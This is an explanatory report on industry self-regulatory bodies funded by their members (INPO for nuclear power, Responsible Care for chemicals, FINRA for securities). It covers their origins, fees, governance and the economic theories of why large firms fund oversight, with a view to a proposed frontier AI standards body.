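# Industry self-regulatory bodies funded by their largest members: nuclear power, chemicals, securities and frontier AI

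## The three bodies: how they began, who pays and who decides

In industry self-regulation, firms set rules for their own conduct and check whether they keep them, usually through a private organisation they fund, called a self-regulatory body. Lawyers, doctors, advertisers and stock exchanges have all governed themselves in similar ways, and so have three American industries in which one firm's failure can do wide damage. Nuclear utilities have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects power plants. Chemical companies have Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that their trade association, the American Chemistry Council (ACC), runs in the United States. Stockbrokers have the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which licenses, examines and punishes them. In September 2026, journalists reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning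 a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The news made it a practical question whether something similar could work for the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Firms have a reason to police each other when they share a reputation, because the public, investors and legislators then blame the whole industry for one firm's failure, and a careless competitor can hurt a careful firm. But each firm also benefits from the others' care whether or not it contributes, so it may be tempted to free ride by staying out, or by joining and ignoring the rules. A body that avoids this problem by relying on its biggest members for money risks capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, or the strongest of them, instead of the public. This risk is greatest when the body has a large funder, meaning a member whose dues make up so much of its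 income that losing them would hurt.

How self-regulation works also depends a good deal on the public backstop, a government regulator that can act if the private body does not. Nuclear plants have the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and chemical plants have the Environmental Protection Agency, among others. Brokers have the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which goes beyond a backstop and supervises self-regulation directly. With limited exceptions, FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can overrule FINRA's decisions. Neither INPO nor Responsible Care is subject to anything like this supervision.

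### Nuclear power: a private inspector with no legal powers

In March 1979, equipment failure, poor design and operator error partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. It remains the most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, and it reported that October. Wallace, a former chief operating officer of the utility Constellation Energy, writes in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011) that industry leaders formed INPO in less than six months, which means they decided to do so before the commission reported. The commission's concerns still influenced INPO. Ellis, a retired admiral who once ran INPO, summarises them in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) as standards, sharing,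 training and simulators.

Both men are insiders, and slides from a talk are weak evidence of how well an institution performs. They are more useful as evidence of INPO's legal form, on which they agree. INPO is a private non-profit corporation with the tax status of a charity under American law. No statute created it or requires utilities to join, but the 26 members that Ellis counted in 2015 were all the nuclear utilities in the country. He attributes this to a single strong leader, William S. Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory.

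INPO evaluates plants and the companies that run them, accredits their training programmes, analyses operating events and sends help. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, end each evaluation with a confidential numerical grade. INPO cannot fine anybody or revoke a licence, but it can take a bad result to the chief executive and then, if nothing changes, to the company's board of directors. Wallace mentions changes in executive leadership and a plant shutdown as outcomes of such pressure. In that case the company itself decides to shut the plant down, since only the NRC can order a shutdown. A poor grade also costs the company money directly, because it affects the plant's insurance premium and coverage.

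By Wallace's account, several members challenged INPO during its first five years, and the industry responded with a review by senior executives that left the institute with more authority. The NRC came to rely on INPO for part of its work. It endorses selected INPO programmes, and INPO accredits training that the NRC would otherwise have to evaluate itself. INPO's supporters say that the government enforces a legal minimum and the institute pushes members to exceed it.

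### Chemicals: a code attached to a trade association

Responsible Care began in Canada in 1979, although people usually describe it as a response to Bhopal, the Indian city where a leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in December 1984. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace it to a one-page, non-binding statement of policy that the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association drew up after an explosion at a chemical factory in Seveso, Italy, and other accidents had brought the industry unwelcome attention. About a dozen companies signed the statement in 1983. Several others balked when the association asked them to sign, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would treat the text as the standard of due diligence after an accident.

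Dow Canada was one of the companies pushing for more. In the early 1980s it had measured public opinion at various distances from its plants. People living within six kilometres had views about Dow in particular, while people further away judged it by their opinion of the chemical industry. Dow's president at the time concluded that the good behaviour of its own plants hardly mattered. This is a clear example of shared reputation, although the evidence comes from the company's own polling. A 1984 survey showing wide distrust of the industry, followed by Bhopal, led the association to make commitment to the statement a condition of membership. It then expanded the one-page statement into six codes of practice with 152 elements, covering everything from research to waste disposal. According to Moffet and colleagues, the companies had also watched regulation multiply in the United States and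 hoped that voluntary action would spare them the same.

The American association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the ACC, followed in 1988. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* dates the American code to 1989, the year the association's board voted to require it of every member. The code has the weakest legal basis of the three. A company accepts Responsible Care because it wants to belong to a trade association, which it can leave at any time, and chemical makers that never joined have no obligations under the programme.

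For years the requirement was weak. At first there was no deadline, and only a consultant hired to add up the results knew how any single company was doing. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to have every practice in place and agreed to name laggards, but only to its own Responsible Care committee. From 1998 each company had to set at least one performance goal and report on it publicly. In June 2000 the board decided to rank the 191 members on parts of the code and circulate the ranking among them. Members could also ask for an outside check by a team of industry managers and selected outsiders, including at least one participant from the local community. This check established only that a company had a management system, so a plan for responding to a transport accident would satisfy the team even if the plan was poor. The association made certification by outside auditors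 compulsory later in the 2000s.

Expulsion is the strongest sanction open to a trade association. The ACC said it had expelled no members when Nash wrote in the early 2000s, though some companies had reportedly resigned under pressure to improve. The Canadian association went slightly further and asked one member to leave because it was not carrying out the programme's public outreach. A company that leaves either association can still make chemicals, so the threat of expulsion matters only as much as the company values membership.

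### Securities: self-regulation by act of Congress

FINRA originated in a statute rather than an accident. The Maloney Act of 1938 added section 15A to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Stock exchanges already disciplined their own members, but thousands of dealers traded securities away from the exchanges, "over the counter", and the young SEC could not monitor them all. The Act allowed dealers to form associations that would register with the SEC and discipline their members under its supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. Membership was formally voluntary until 1983, when Congress made it compulsory for nearly all firms dealing with the public. In 2007 the NASD merged with the arm of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated brokerage firms, and the combined body took the name FINRA.

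FINRA is still a private corporation. For tax purposes it is classed with business leagues, while INPO is classed as a charity. Tax status is a poor guide to how close either body is to government. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) describes about 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered people, overseen under federal securities law. In a progress report on its programme of rule changes, FINRA (2026) sets out the fixed process for making rules. The board authorises a proposal, FINRA files it with the SEC, the public comments, and the SEC generally has up to 240 days from publication to approve or reject it. SEC staff examine FINRA throughout the year, and every three years the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, evaluates how well the SEC does this.

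Since the law requires membership, losing it ends a firm's business with the public. FINRA can also fine firms and individuals, suspend them, order them to repay customers, and bar a person from working for any member firm. One firm threatened with expulsion has challenged these powers as unconstitutional. In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people and suspended 235. It suspended four firms, expelled one and ordered $17.1 million in restitution. These figures don't measure how much misconduct occurred, but they show that FINRA regularly uses its powers, and against individuals far more than firms. FINRA is moving certain lower-risk firms from a routine examination every four years to one every six, with monitoring in between.

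### What the members pay

Industry dues fund INPO, but neither Ellis nor Wallace gives the formula, the total or any company's share. With 26 members in 2015, the average share was a little under 4 per cent. A utility with a dozen reactors probably pays more than a utility with one, but this is an inference from how such dues tend to work, so it is weak evidence about who controls INPO.

It is even harder to work out what companies pay for the chemical programme. Nash describes the usual arrangement, in which a trade association raises its operating revenue from members' fees and dues, but this doesn't show how much the largest chemical companies contribute to the ACC. Even an exact figure would be slightly misleading, because dues fund the ACC's lobbying as well as Responsible Care. In Canada, the industry's association raised its dues significantly soon after introducing the programme,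 to pay for workshops, guides, reporting systems and an advisory committee. Companies also had to train staff, write procedures for each of the six codes and change their processes at their own expense, which Moffet and colleagues describe as a particular deterrent for small firms.

FINRA must file its fees with the SEC, which publishes them, so outsiders can see what it charges down to fractions of a cent. The law requires FINRA to charge "reasonable" fees and spread them equitably among its members. Most of its income comes from three charges, each tied to something that makes a firm costly to oversee.

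The gross income assessment is an annual charge on a firm's revenue, excluding commodities income. Each rate applies only to the revenue within its band, as with income tax brackets. For firms with revenue above $25 million, FINRA uses the previous year's revenue or a three-year average, whichever produces the higher bill. The rates below come from FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule*.

| Slice of annual revenue | Rate in 2024 | Rate in 2026 | Rate in 2029 |
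|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1 million | $1,200 flat | $1,200 flat | $1,200 flat |
| $1 million to $25 million | 0.1732% | 0.1827% | 0.2280% |
| $25 million to $50 million | 0.3705% | 0.3909% | 0.4877% |
| $50 million to $100 million | 0.0738% | 0.0779% | 0.0972% |
| $100 million to $5 billion | 0.0520% | 0.0549% | 0.0685% |
| $5 billion to $25 billion | 0.0566% | 0.0597% | 0.0745% |
| Above $25 billion | 0.1219% | 0.1286% | 0.1604% |

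The rates do not rise steadily from one revenue bracket to the next. In 2026, a firm with $10 million of revenue owes $17,643, or 0.18 per cent of it. A firm with $50 million owes $142,773, or 0.29 per cent, and one with $30 billion owes about $21.2 million, or 0.07 per cent. The biggest firms therefore pay the most in dollars but a smaller share of their revenue than a mid-sized brokerage does, at least for this fee.

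The personnel assessment is an annual charge for each registered person. In 2026 it ranges from $245 in the tier for up to five people to $225 in the tier for 26 or more. The trading activity fee applies to sales of securities. For shares it is $0.000195 each, up to $9.79 per trade, so selling a thousand shares costs about 20 cents. There are also fees for particular services, such as registration, qualifying examinations, arbitration and the review of advertisements.

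Member firms pay these charges, but investors and brokers bear some of the cost. In its fee filing, published by the SEC as *Proposed Rule Change To Adjust FINRA Fees* (2024), FINRA reported on a sample of about 40 firms and found that most of those serving ordinary investors passed the trading activity fee on to their customers. FINRA does not know how widespread this practice is. Many firms also recover the personnel assessment from their own brokers.

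The same filing is the best evidence of how much FINRA depends on its largest members. Large firms, those with more than 500 registered people, make up under 5 per cent of the membership and supply about 67 per cent of the fees. Small firms, those with 150 or fewer, make up 89 per cent of the membership and supply 12 per cent. FINRA acknowledges that large firms subsidise small ones and gives three reasons: heavy fees could keep new firms out, large firms gain most when the public trusts the markets, and misconduct at a large firm does more damage to that trust. As evidence of the subsidy, it notes that small firms take up 57 per cent of examination time and large firms 32 per cent. These figures probably overstate the subsidy because they leave out market surveillance, a cost that rises with trading and is therefore greater for larger firms.

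Although a twentieth of FINRA's members pay two-thirds of the fees, that money comes from many firms. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) reported 156 large firms in April 2026, which would put the average large firm's share of the fees below half of one per cent. The $30 billion firm in the example above would contribute, through its gross income assessment, about 1.3 per cent of the operating revenue that FINRA budgeted for the year. Its other fees would add to that, and the largest single share is unknown because the filing breaks the money down by size class and not by company. Still, these figures make it seem unlikely that any one member's departure would cripple FINRA, and no member can leave without giving up the business.

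FINRA's budget is large for a private regulator. Its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating revenue of $1,623.4 million, of which $1,089.2 million comes from regulatory fees, $420.3 million from fees for services to firms and the public, and $113.9 million from contract work, mainly for stock exchanges. It projects operating expenses of $1,224.1 million, about 10 per cent less than in the 2025 budget, after voluntary buyouts and a reorganisation. The audited accounts for 2025 show operating revenue of $1,663.0 million, including $647.6 million from the gross income and personnel assessments combined, before rebates. These accounts are not exactly comparable with the budget because they also cover subsidiaries.

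FINRA budgets each year as if it will collect no fines. Fines came to $77.6 million in the 2025 accounts, equal to less than 5 per cent of operating revenue. FINRA sets no target for them and does not consider them when deciding staff pay. These rules are meant to remove any temptation to punish firms for revenue. The board or its finance committee must approve every use of the money. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists the permitted uses, which include investor education, training and new technology. Fines can also top up the reserves when these run low, so they are not completely separate from FINRA's other finances.

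FINRA's reserves are unusual. The NASD once owned the Nasdaq stock market, and the proceeds of selling it remain in an investment portfolio that returned $222.2 million in 2025, well over a tenth of what FINRA spent. The board aims to keep at least a year's expenditure in reserve. Reserves this large give a regulator some room to displease those who pay its fees. But the board has returned $50 million of the fees for 2024 and $100 million for 2025. FINRA presents the rebates as what a non-profit should do with a surplus. A critic might ask why FINRA did not spend the surplus on more oversight, and the reason cannot be found in the accounts.

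### Who has the votes

Wallace describes INPO's board as made up of chief executives and other senior executives from the industry, so the people who run the inspected plants also govern the inspector. Supporters see this as a strength, since a chief executive will listen to a peer. Ellis nonetheless lists independence from the board and the members among the reasons INPO works, and describes the directors as "legally distant, practically influential". He also stresses that the institute's own chief executive comes from outside the industry. This independence rests on custom and on the character of the people involved, and the structure Ellis describes gives the public no vote.

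The ACC's board also consists of executives from member firms, if it follows the pattern that Nash describes for American trade associations. The board made the decisions about Responsible Care's deadlines, about ranking the members and about who should see the results. Outsiders served on verification teams but had no share in those decisions. Canada's association involved outsiders earlier and more deeply. Its national advisory panel of twelve unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, went through each draft code six or seven times, and panel members then helped revise the final texts. The panel's role was still only advisory.

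Of the three bodies, only FINRA formally guarantees that insiders on its board cannot outvote everybody else. The by-law set out in FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires governors who represent the public to outnumber those who represent the industry. The current board of 22, as FINRA lists it, has 11 public seats, 10 industry seats and one for the chief executive. Public governors may have no material business relationship with a brokerage firm or a self-regulatory body.

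Seven of the industry seats are elected, under rules that almost entirely separate votes from fees. Small firms elect three governors, large firms three and mid-size firms one, with each firm voting only in its own class. The 156 large firms thus have as many elected seats as the 2,847 small ones, though they pay more than five times as much in total. Large firms are heavily over-represented relative to their number but under-represented relative to their fees. The board appoints the public governors and fills the other three industry seats, which the by-laws reserve for particular kinds of business. It chooses all these appointees from candidates nominated by its own nominating committee. Someone the committee passes over can still stand for an elected seat with petitions from 3 per cent of the firms in the class, which in 2026 meant five large firms or 86 small ones.

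A board that chooses its own public members can satisfy the by-law and still come to favour the industry. In August 2026 the public governors included a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, two former directors of the SEC's trading and markets division and a former head of the Ontario Securities Commission. The chair was an industry governor, the chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial. The *FINRA Governance Review* from PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, points out that the transaction costs the public pays are revenue for FINRA's member firms. It argues that this creates "the perception, if not the reality" that FINRA is slow to back reforms that would reduce the industry's profits by lowering those costs or protecting investors better. PIABA's members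 have a financial interest in these disputes, and a governor's old job is weak evidence of how that governor votes. But the complaint does show a limit of counting seats, because the rule excludes only people with current ties to the industry, and someone who spent a career there can still be a public governor.

The table sets the three bodies side by side.

| | INPO | Responsible Care (ACC) | FINRA |
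|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Canada, 1979; United States, 1988, after Bhopal | Maloney Act, 1938; NASD, 1939; merger, 2007 |
| **Legal basis** | Private non-profit; no statute | Condition of joining a trade association | Private non-profit registered under federal securities law |
| **Who belongs** | All US nuclear utilities, by industry ultimatum | Chemical companies that choose to join the ACC | Nearly all firms that deal in securities with the public, by law |
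| **Strongest sanction** | Pressure through the company's board, which can lead to a shutdown; dearer insurance | Expulsion from the association, unused by the ACC's account in the early 2000s | Expulsion of a firm or a bar on an individual, either of which ends the right to do business |
| **Income** | Dues from utilities | Dues from members, which also pay for lobbying | $1,623.4 million budgeted for 2026; large firms pay about 67% of fees |
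| **Board** | Chief executives and senior executives | Executives of member firms | 11 public governors, 10 from industry, 1 chief executive |
| **Government's role** | NRC licenses plants and endorses some INPO programmes | Environmental and safety agencies regulate plants separately | SEC approves rules, examines FINRA and can overrule it |

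## Theory: why a large firm would pay to oversee its whole industry

The law requires brokerage firms to pay for FINRA, but no law required nuclear utilities to fund INPO or chemical companies to fund Responsible Care. These companies could have tried to free ride, so it is not obvious why any of them would volunteer to pay, or why the largest would agree to pay the most.

### When one member will pay for everyone

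Economists call a good collective when whoever provides it for a group cannot keep the other members from enjoying it. Examples include an industry's good name and a tariff that protects all its firms. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that groups often fail to obtain collective goods that all their members want, because each member bears the full cost of its contribution but gets only a fraction of the benefit. He made an exception for groups in which one member has a large enough stake.

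If a good is worth V to the whole group and costs C, a member that receives a fraction F of that value gains by paying the entire cost whenever F × V is greater than C. A firm that receives 30 per cent of the benefit will therefore pay alone for a good if its value to the industry is more than three and a third times its cost.

Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough to pay for everything alone. In an "intermediate" group no member would do that, but the members are few enough to notice who contributes, and the outcome depends on whether they can agree. The 26 nuclear utilities look like an intermediate group. FINRA's 3,200 firms are closer to what Olson calls a "latent" group, in which nobody would notice one missing contribution. A latent group needs coercion or some other "selective incentive", a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member contributes.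 One of his examples is the American Medical Association, which kept doctors paying dues partly by helping to defend them against malpractice suits and by publishing journals they needed. FINRA controls a more valuable incentive, the right to do business with the public.

Even a privileged group provides less of the good than would be best for its members as a whole. The large member stops paying once the next improvement would cost more than its own share of the benefit, even if the others would gain much more. By then the smaller members already have more than they would have bought for themselves, so they add nothing. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he disclaims any moral judgement. The large member could threaten to contribute less unless the others help, but they have little reason to believe it because the large member would suffer most.

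As evidence, Olson cites the political scientist V. O. Key, who wrote that in almost half of trade associations a handful of members paid nearly 50 per cent of the cost. This fits the argument, but the same would be true of any association that charged dues in proportion to sales in an industry with a few big companies.

### What kind of oversight the firm would buy

A firm that pays for industry oversight must also submit to it, whereas a firm that pays for a tariff campaign faces no such burden when it benefits from the tariff. The staff, equipment and delays that result from inspections can cost far more than the dues.

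Suppose an accident anywhere in an industry would cost its firms $200 billion and outsiders $400 billion. One firm has 30 per cent of the industry. Because the firms share a reputation, it would bear 30 per cent of the industry's loss whichever firm had the accident. Strict oversight would cut the yearly probability of an accident by one percentage point, cost $300 million a year to run, and cost the large firm another $400 million a year in compliance. Lenient oversight would cut the probability by half a percentage point, cost $200 million a year to run, and cost the large firm $50 million a year in compliance. Compliance costs are proportional to firm size, so the whole industry would spend $1,333 million a year complying with strict oversight and $167 million a year complying with lenient oversight.

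The yearly benefit of oversight is the reduction in the yearly probability of an accident multiplied by the cost of an accident. A reduction of one percentage point, with an accident costing $200 billion, is worth $2 billion a year, and the large firm's 30 per cent share of that is $600 million.

| Millions of dollars a year | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm's share of the losses avoided | 600 | 300 |
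| Cost of running the body | −300 | −200 |
| Large firm's own compliance | −400 | −50 |
| **Large firm's result if it funds the body alone** | **−100** | **+50** |
| Losses avoided by the whole industry | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Losses avoided by outsiders | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost of running the body | −300 | −200 |
| All firms' compliance | −1,333 | −167 |
| **Result for society** | **+4,367** | **+2,633** |

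The firm would willingly fund lenient oversight on its own but would refuse to fund strict oversight, which is worth about $1.7 billion a year more to society. It would bear only $60 billion of the harm from a $600 billion accident, so it considers only a tenth of that harm when deciding what to fund.

The large firm would prefer lenient oversight even if the other firms, which pay nothing towards the body, shared its cost. If every firm paid dues in proportion to its size, the large firm would gain $110 million a year from strict oversight and $190 million from lenient oversight. Sharing the cost therefore makes strict oversight worth having, but still less profitable than lenient oversight. The industry as a whole would also gain less from strict oversight ($367 million) than from lenient oversight ($633 million). This is because most of the harm falls on outsiders, which no arrangement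 of dues among the firms can change.

Liability could change the large firm's preference for lenient oversight. If courts made the industry pay a quarter of outsiders' losses, an accident would cost the industry $300 billion, and the large firm funding the body alone would gain $200 million a year from either strict or lenient oversight. With any greater liability, it would prefer strict oversight. Bankruptcy has the opposite effect. A firm worth only $40 billion cannot lose $60 billion, so its benefit from lenient oversight falls from $300 million to $200 million. That is less than the $250 million it would spend, so it would not fund the body at all.

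If the same industry were divided into ten equal firms, a firm that acted alone would get a tenth of the resulting benefit, as Olson notes in *collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry on his theory.

| One of ten equal firms, millions of dollars a year | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the losses avoided | 200 | 100 |
| Own compliance | −133 | −17 |
| Result if it funds the body alone | −233 | −117 |
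| Result if all ten share the running cost | +37 | +63 |

No firm would now fund either version alone, but all ten would gain from a joint body and might still manage to create one. Assume that the benefit of lenient oversight grows with the number of firms it covers, while the body costs $200 million to run however many join. With six members, each receives $60 million in avoided losses and pays $50 million in dues and compliance. With five, each receives $50 million and pays about $57 million, so the body collapses. Each of the six members therefore has a reason to stay, because its departure would end the arrangement. The other four firms get the $60 million free. Every firm would prefer to be one of those four, so the founders must bargain over who joins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes this difficulty for any subgroup that could profitably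 pay for everybody.

The example also makes the strong assumption that firms obey a body they don't pay for. A firm with 5 per cent of the industry would spend about $67 million a year complying with strict oversight. If its own carelessness undid a twentieth of the improvement in safety, it would lose only $5 million, so it would do better to ignore the rules. Even if a rich firm pays to inspect the whole industry, the body still needs a way to make the other firms comply. INPO can put pressure on firms through their boards and insurance premiums, FINRA has legal authority, and Responsible Care in its early years could do little more than threaten expulsion.

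### The threat of legislation

Firms may also fear new laws, with or without an accident. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a model in which voters who want a pollution law must first spend time and money organising. Firms act before the voters do, and any voluntary cut in pollution leaves less for a law to achieve. The firms therefore cut just enough that voters no longer find a law worth fighting for.

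A voluntary cut can leave both firms and voters better off, because neither spends anything on a political fight, but it is likely to be weaker than the law would have been. Whether firms make one depends on how easily voters can organise. Firms do nothing if voters can hardly organise, because they have nothing to fear. When organising is easy, only a very large cut would stop voters from pushing for a law, and firms may prefer to risk legislation.

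In the same invented industry, suppose a harsh law would leave the large firm $1 billion a year worse off, and that strict self-regulation would prevent the law but lenient self-regulation would not. If the chance of the law is 20 per cent, doing nothing costs the firm an expected $200 million. Lenient oversight brings in $50 million but leaves the threat in place, for an expected loss of $150 million. Strict oversight loses $100 million, so it is now the best choice. At a 10 per cent chance, the expected loss is $50 million under lenient oversight and $100 million under strict oversight, so the firm goes back to the lenient version. The firm prefers strict oversight only when the chance of the law is above 15 per cent, even though the danger of accidents is the same in every case.

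Maxwell and colleagues also tested their idea on American data and found that toxic releases fell more where membership of conservation groups, their measure of political threat, was higher. This is suggestive, but places with many conservationists may also have stricter local officials or more demanding customers. The finding also concerns what firms did about their own pollution, whereas a self-regulatory body requires firms to cooperate. Escaping a law is a collective good, because firms that did nothing to prevent the law escape it too. The threat of a law therefore gives firms more reason to cooperate, but each is still tempted to leave the work to others.

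### Enforcing just enough to keep government out

Legislators act rarely, but an agency such as the SEC can send in its own investigators at any time. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory body that faces the threat of such investigations. The model concerns fraud, so it fits securities brokers better than nuclear plant operators.

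In the model, a customer hires an agent to make an investment that may turn out well or badly. Only the agent sees the result, so a dishonest agent can report a good result as bad and pocket the difference. The customer can discourage this by giving the agent a generous share of good results. Investigations also discourage it, because an agent who expects to be caught will tell the truth for a smaller share. Agents therefore earn less when there is more investigation.

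DeMarzo and colleagues assume that the self-regulatory body wants whatever is best for its members, the agents. It therefore investigates less often than customers would choose. *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (2000), an earlier version of the work by DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, adds that the body sets lower penalties, and that its control over enforcement can be worth as much to the agents as a monopoly. No agent cheats in this model, because customers always pay enough to prevent it. Lax enforcement does harm by making honest service too expensive, which keeps some customers away. A low number of recorded frauds would therefore be poor evidence that a body was enforcing its rules well.

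Investigating costs the government more than it costs the self-regulatory body, but the government acts for the customers and will make up any shortfall it sees in the body's work. The body prefers to do the work itself, so it investigates just enough that the government never needs to start.

Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, turned the model into a small game in which the self-regulatory body and the government each choose how many of the reported bad results to investigate. Each cell below gives the self-regulatory body's payoff first and the government's second.

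| | Government investigates none | Government investigates 32% | Government investigates 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Body investigates none** | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
| **Body investigates 32%** | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
| **Body investigates 67%** | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

Without a government, only the first column applies. The body chooses 32 per cent and earns 17, although customers would be better off at 67 per cent. With a government, the body chooses first and the government responds. If the body investigates nothing, the government's best reply is 67 per cent, and the body earns 8. If the body chooses 32 per cent, the government adds 32 per cent and the body earns 10. The body therefore chooses 67 per cent, because the government then does not investigate and the body earns 11.

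All this depends on the government seeing how much the body actually investigates. Van Koten considers the case where it sees only a promise. A body that has promised 67 per cent, and expects the government to stay out, can raise its payoff from 11 to 17 by secretly dropping to 32 per cent. The government knows this, so it doesn't rely on the promise. The only stable outcome is the top right cell, where the government does all the investigating and both sides are worse off than they could have been.

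Van Koten tested three variants of this second version with 216 people in a Prague laboratory. In the main variant, fewer than half of the pairs typically reached the predicted outcome in the first three rounds, but 75 to 85 per cent did in the last few of the ten. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (van Koten and Ortmann, 2016) reports support for the original prediction when the body moved first and the government could see its choice. Participants in both experiments could see the payoffs, so the results show that people can reach these outcomes but provide little evidence on whether real regulators face payoffs like these.

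Van Koten concludes that government may need only light supervision to check that a self-regulatory body carries out the enforcement it has announced. The SEC's examinations of FINRA can serve this purpose, but Responsible Care had no equivalent.

Self-regulation can also weaken other kinds of discipline. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) presents a further model, in which customers can punish suspected cheats by damaging their reputations. Agents can then gain from setting up a body to investigate themselves, because its investigations displace the reputational penalties. Customers can end up worse off than they would be without the body.

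### Rules that cost rivals more

The motives described so far would lead a large firm to want only as much oversight as it needs to avoid accidents, laws or inspectors. It might want much more if the rules hurt its competitors. Olson observed that firms welcome others when they seek a benefit all of them can enjoy, such as a tax cut, but want as few rivals as possible when they divide up a market. Organisations that do both have reasons to admit newcomers and reasons to exclude them. A safety body can face the same conflict, because its members share a reputation and compete for the same customers.

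Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a firm can drive competitors out by raising their costs as well as by undercutting their prices. Cutting prices loses money now in the hope of higher profits once the rival has gone. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable even if the rival survives, because a competitor with higher costs usually charges more or produces less. Salop and Scheffman (1987) add that this makes the strategy more credible, and that it does not necessarily require classical market power.

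Suppose the firm in the earlier example, which would lose $100 million a year by funding strict oversight alone, sells $60 billion of goods a year. Compliance costs its smaller rivals more per unit because they must spread the cost of the same lawyers, auditors and paperwork over fewer sales. If the rivals' higher costs raise the market price by half of one per cent, the large firm earns another $300 million on the same sales. Strict oversight then brings it a net $200 million a year, compared with $50 million for the lenient version. A price rise of a quarter of one per cent would make the two equally profitable. Customers pay for this through higher prices, though they may get a safer industry in return.

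Under this account, large firms gain an advantage only if the rules weigh more heavily on small firms and small firms cannot avoid them. The Canadian chemical programme weighed more heavily on small companies, but they could stay out. Small brokers cannot avoid FINRA's rules, but its fees favour them, so any advantage to large brokers would have to come from the cost of complying with the rules. Critics of AI safety rules accuse the leading developers of seeking this kind of advantage.

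A strict rule might both raise rivals' costs and prevent accidents, so the motive of the firm that proposed it does not show whether the rule is good.

### What the evidence can test

The four accounts can all be partly true of the same body, but they lead to different expectations.

| Account | Who joins or pays | How strict enforcement is | What happens when the threat of government action fades |
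|---|---|---|---|
| A large stake (Olson) | The largest firms pay; small ones need a reward or a push | As strict as suits the largest funder | Little, while an accident would still hurt every firm |
| Threat of legislation (Maxwell and colleagues) | Firms that a new law would hurt most | Just strict enough to prevent the law | Effort falls |
| Keeping a regulator out (DeMarzo and colleagues) | The model takes membership for granted | Laxer than customers want, but strict enough that the regulator stays away | Effort falls |
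| Raising rivals' costs (Salop and Scheffman) | Large firms want membership to be compulsory; small ones resist | Strictest where compliance hurts small rivals most | Little, since the profit comes from the market |

Membership is easy to observe, but a firm's size alone does not show why it joined. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, sorts firms by whether they join and whether they actually improve. Leaders do both, free riders do neither, loners improve without joining, and laggards join without improving. Laggards gain most from a programme that does not check its members' performance, because membership makes them look better at almost no cost. Lenox reports signs of this adverse selection in Responsible Care. A test for it should compare members with similar non-members, both on how clean or safe they were before the members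 joined and on how fast they improved afterwards. This comparison is impossible where every firm belongs, as in nuclear power.

Researchers cannot observe how strict enforcement ought to be, so they have to look for patterns in actual enforcement. If large funders get the oversight that suits them, a body should treat them more leniently than small members for the same misconduct, as it would if large firms used the rules against small ones. This pattern could also have an innocent explanation, such as large firms having better compliance departments, so a fair test has to compare similar offences. If the body is mainly trying to keep a regulator out, its enforcement against both large and small members should tighten when the regulator starts asking questions.

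Predictions about whether effort fades are the hardest to test, because a disaster usually raises several pressures at once. After Three Mile Island, utilities had reason to fear another accident, a hostile Congress and a tougher NRC, so every account except the one about rivals predicts that they would act. The accounts predict different behavior only later, when politicians have lost interest but another accident would cost as much as before. If a body kept up its standards through such a period, that would be evidence against the idea that firms were only trying to avoid a law. Relaxed standards would be harder to interpret, since the members might have become safer or might only have come to believe they were.

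## What case studies and operating records show about nuclear power

No American power reactor has melted down in the 47 years since Three Mile Island, and the plants have become far more reliable. INPO's supporters give it much of the credit. Because INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, the evidence about how it treats particular plants comes mainly from insiders, a few documents that became public and one academic study. The operating statistics are public, but they are much better evidence that the plants improved than of why they did.

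### How INPO evaluates a plant

INPO visits every plant on a regular cycle. The visits were about 17 months apart when GAO, the audit arm of Congress, published *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). By 2010 they were about two years apart, according to Ellis's testimony to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill commission, reported in World Nuclear News's *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

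The evaluators work from a list of performance objectives that INPO develops with its members. Plants see the list in advance, and Ellis calls it an "open book quiz". Each objective describes a result, and the plant decides how to achieve it. One from 1985 was for managers and supervisors to monitor the station's activities to improve every aspect of its operation. Nobody can measure compliance with an instruction that broad, so a lot depends on the evaluators' judgement.

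Some members of INPO's plant inspection teams work for INPO, and the rest are peers on loan from other utilities. About 13,000 experts had taken part by 2010. The peers know from their own jobs what a well-run control room looks like, and they take ideas back to their own plants. Utilities could lend each other staff fairly easily because, as Ellis points out, most served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no commercial secrets to protect.

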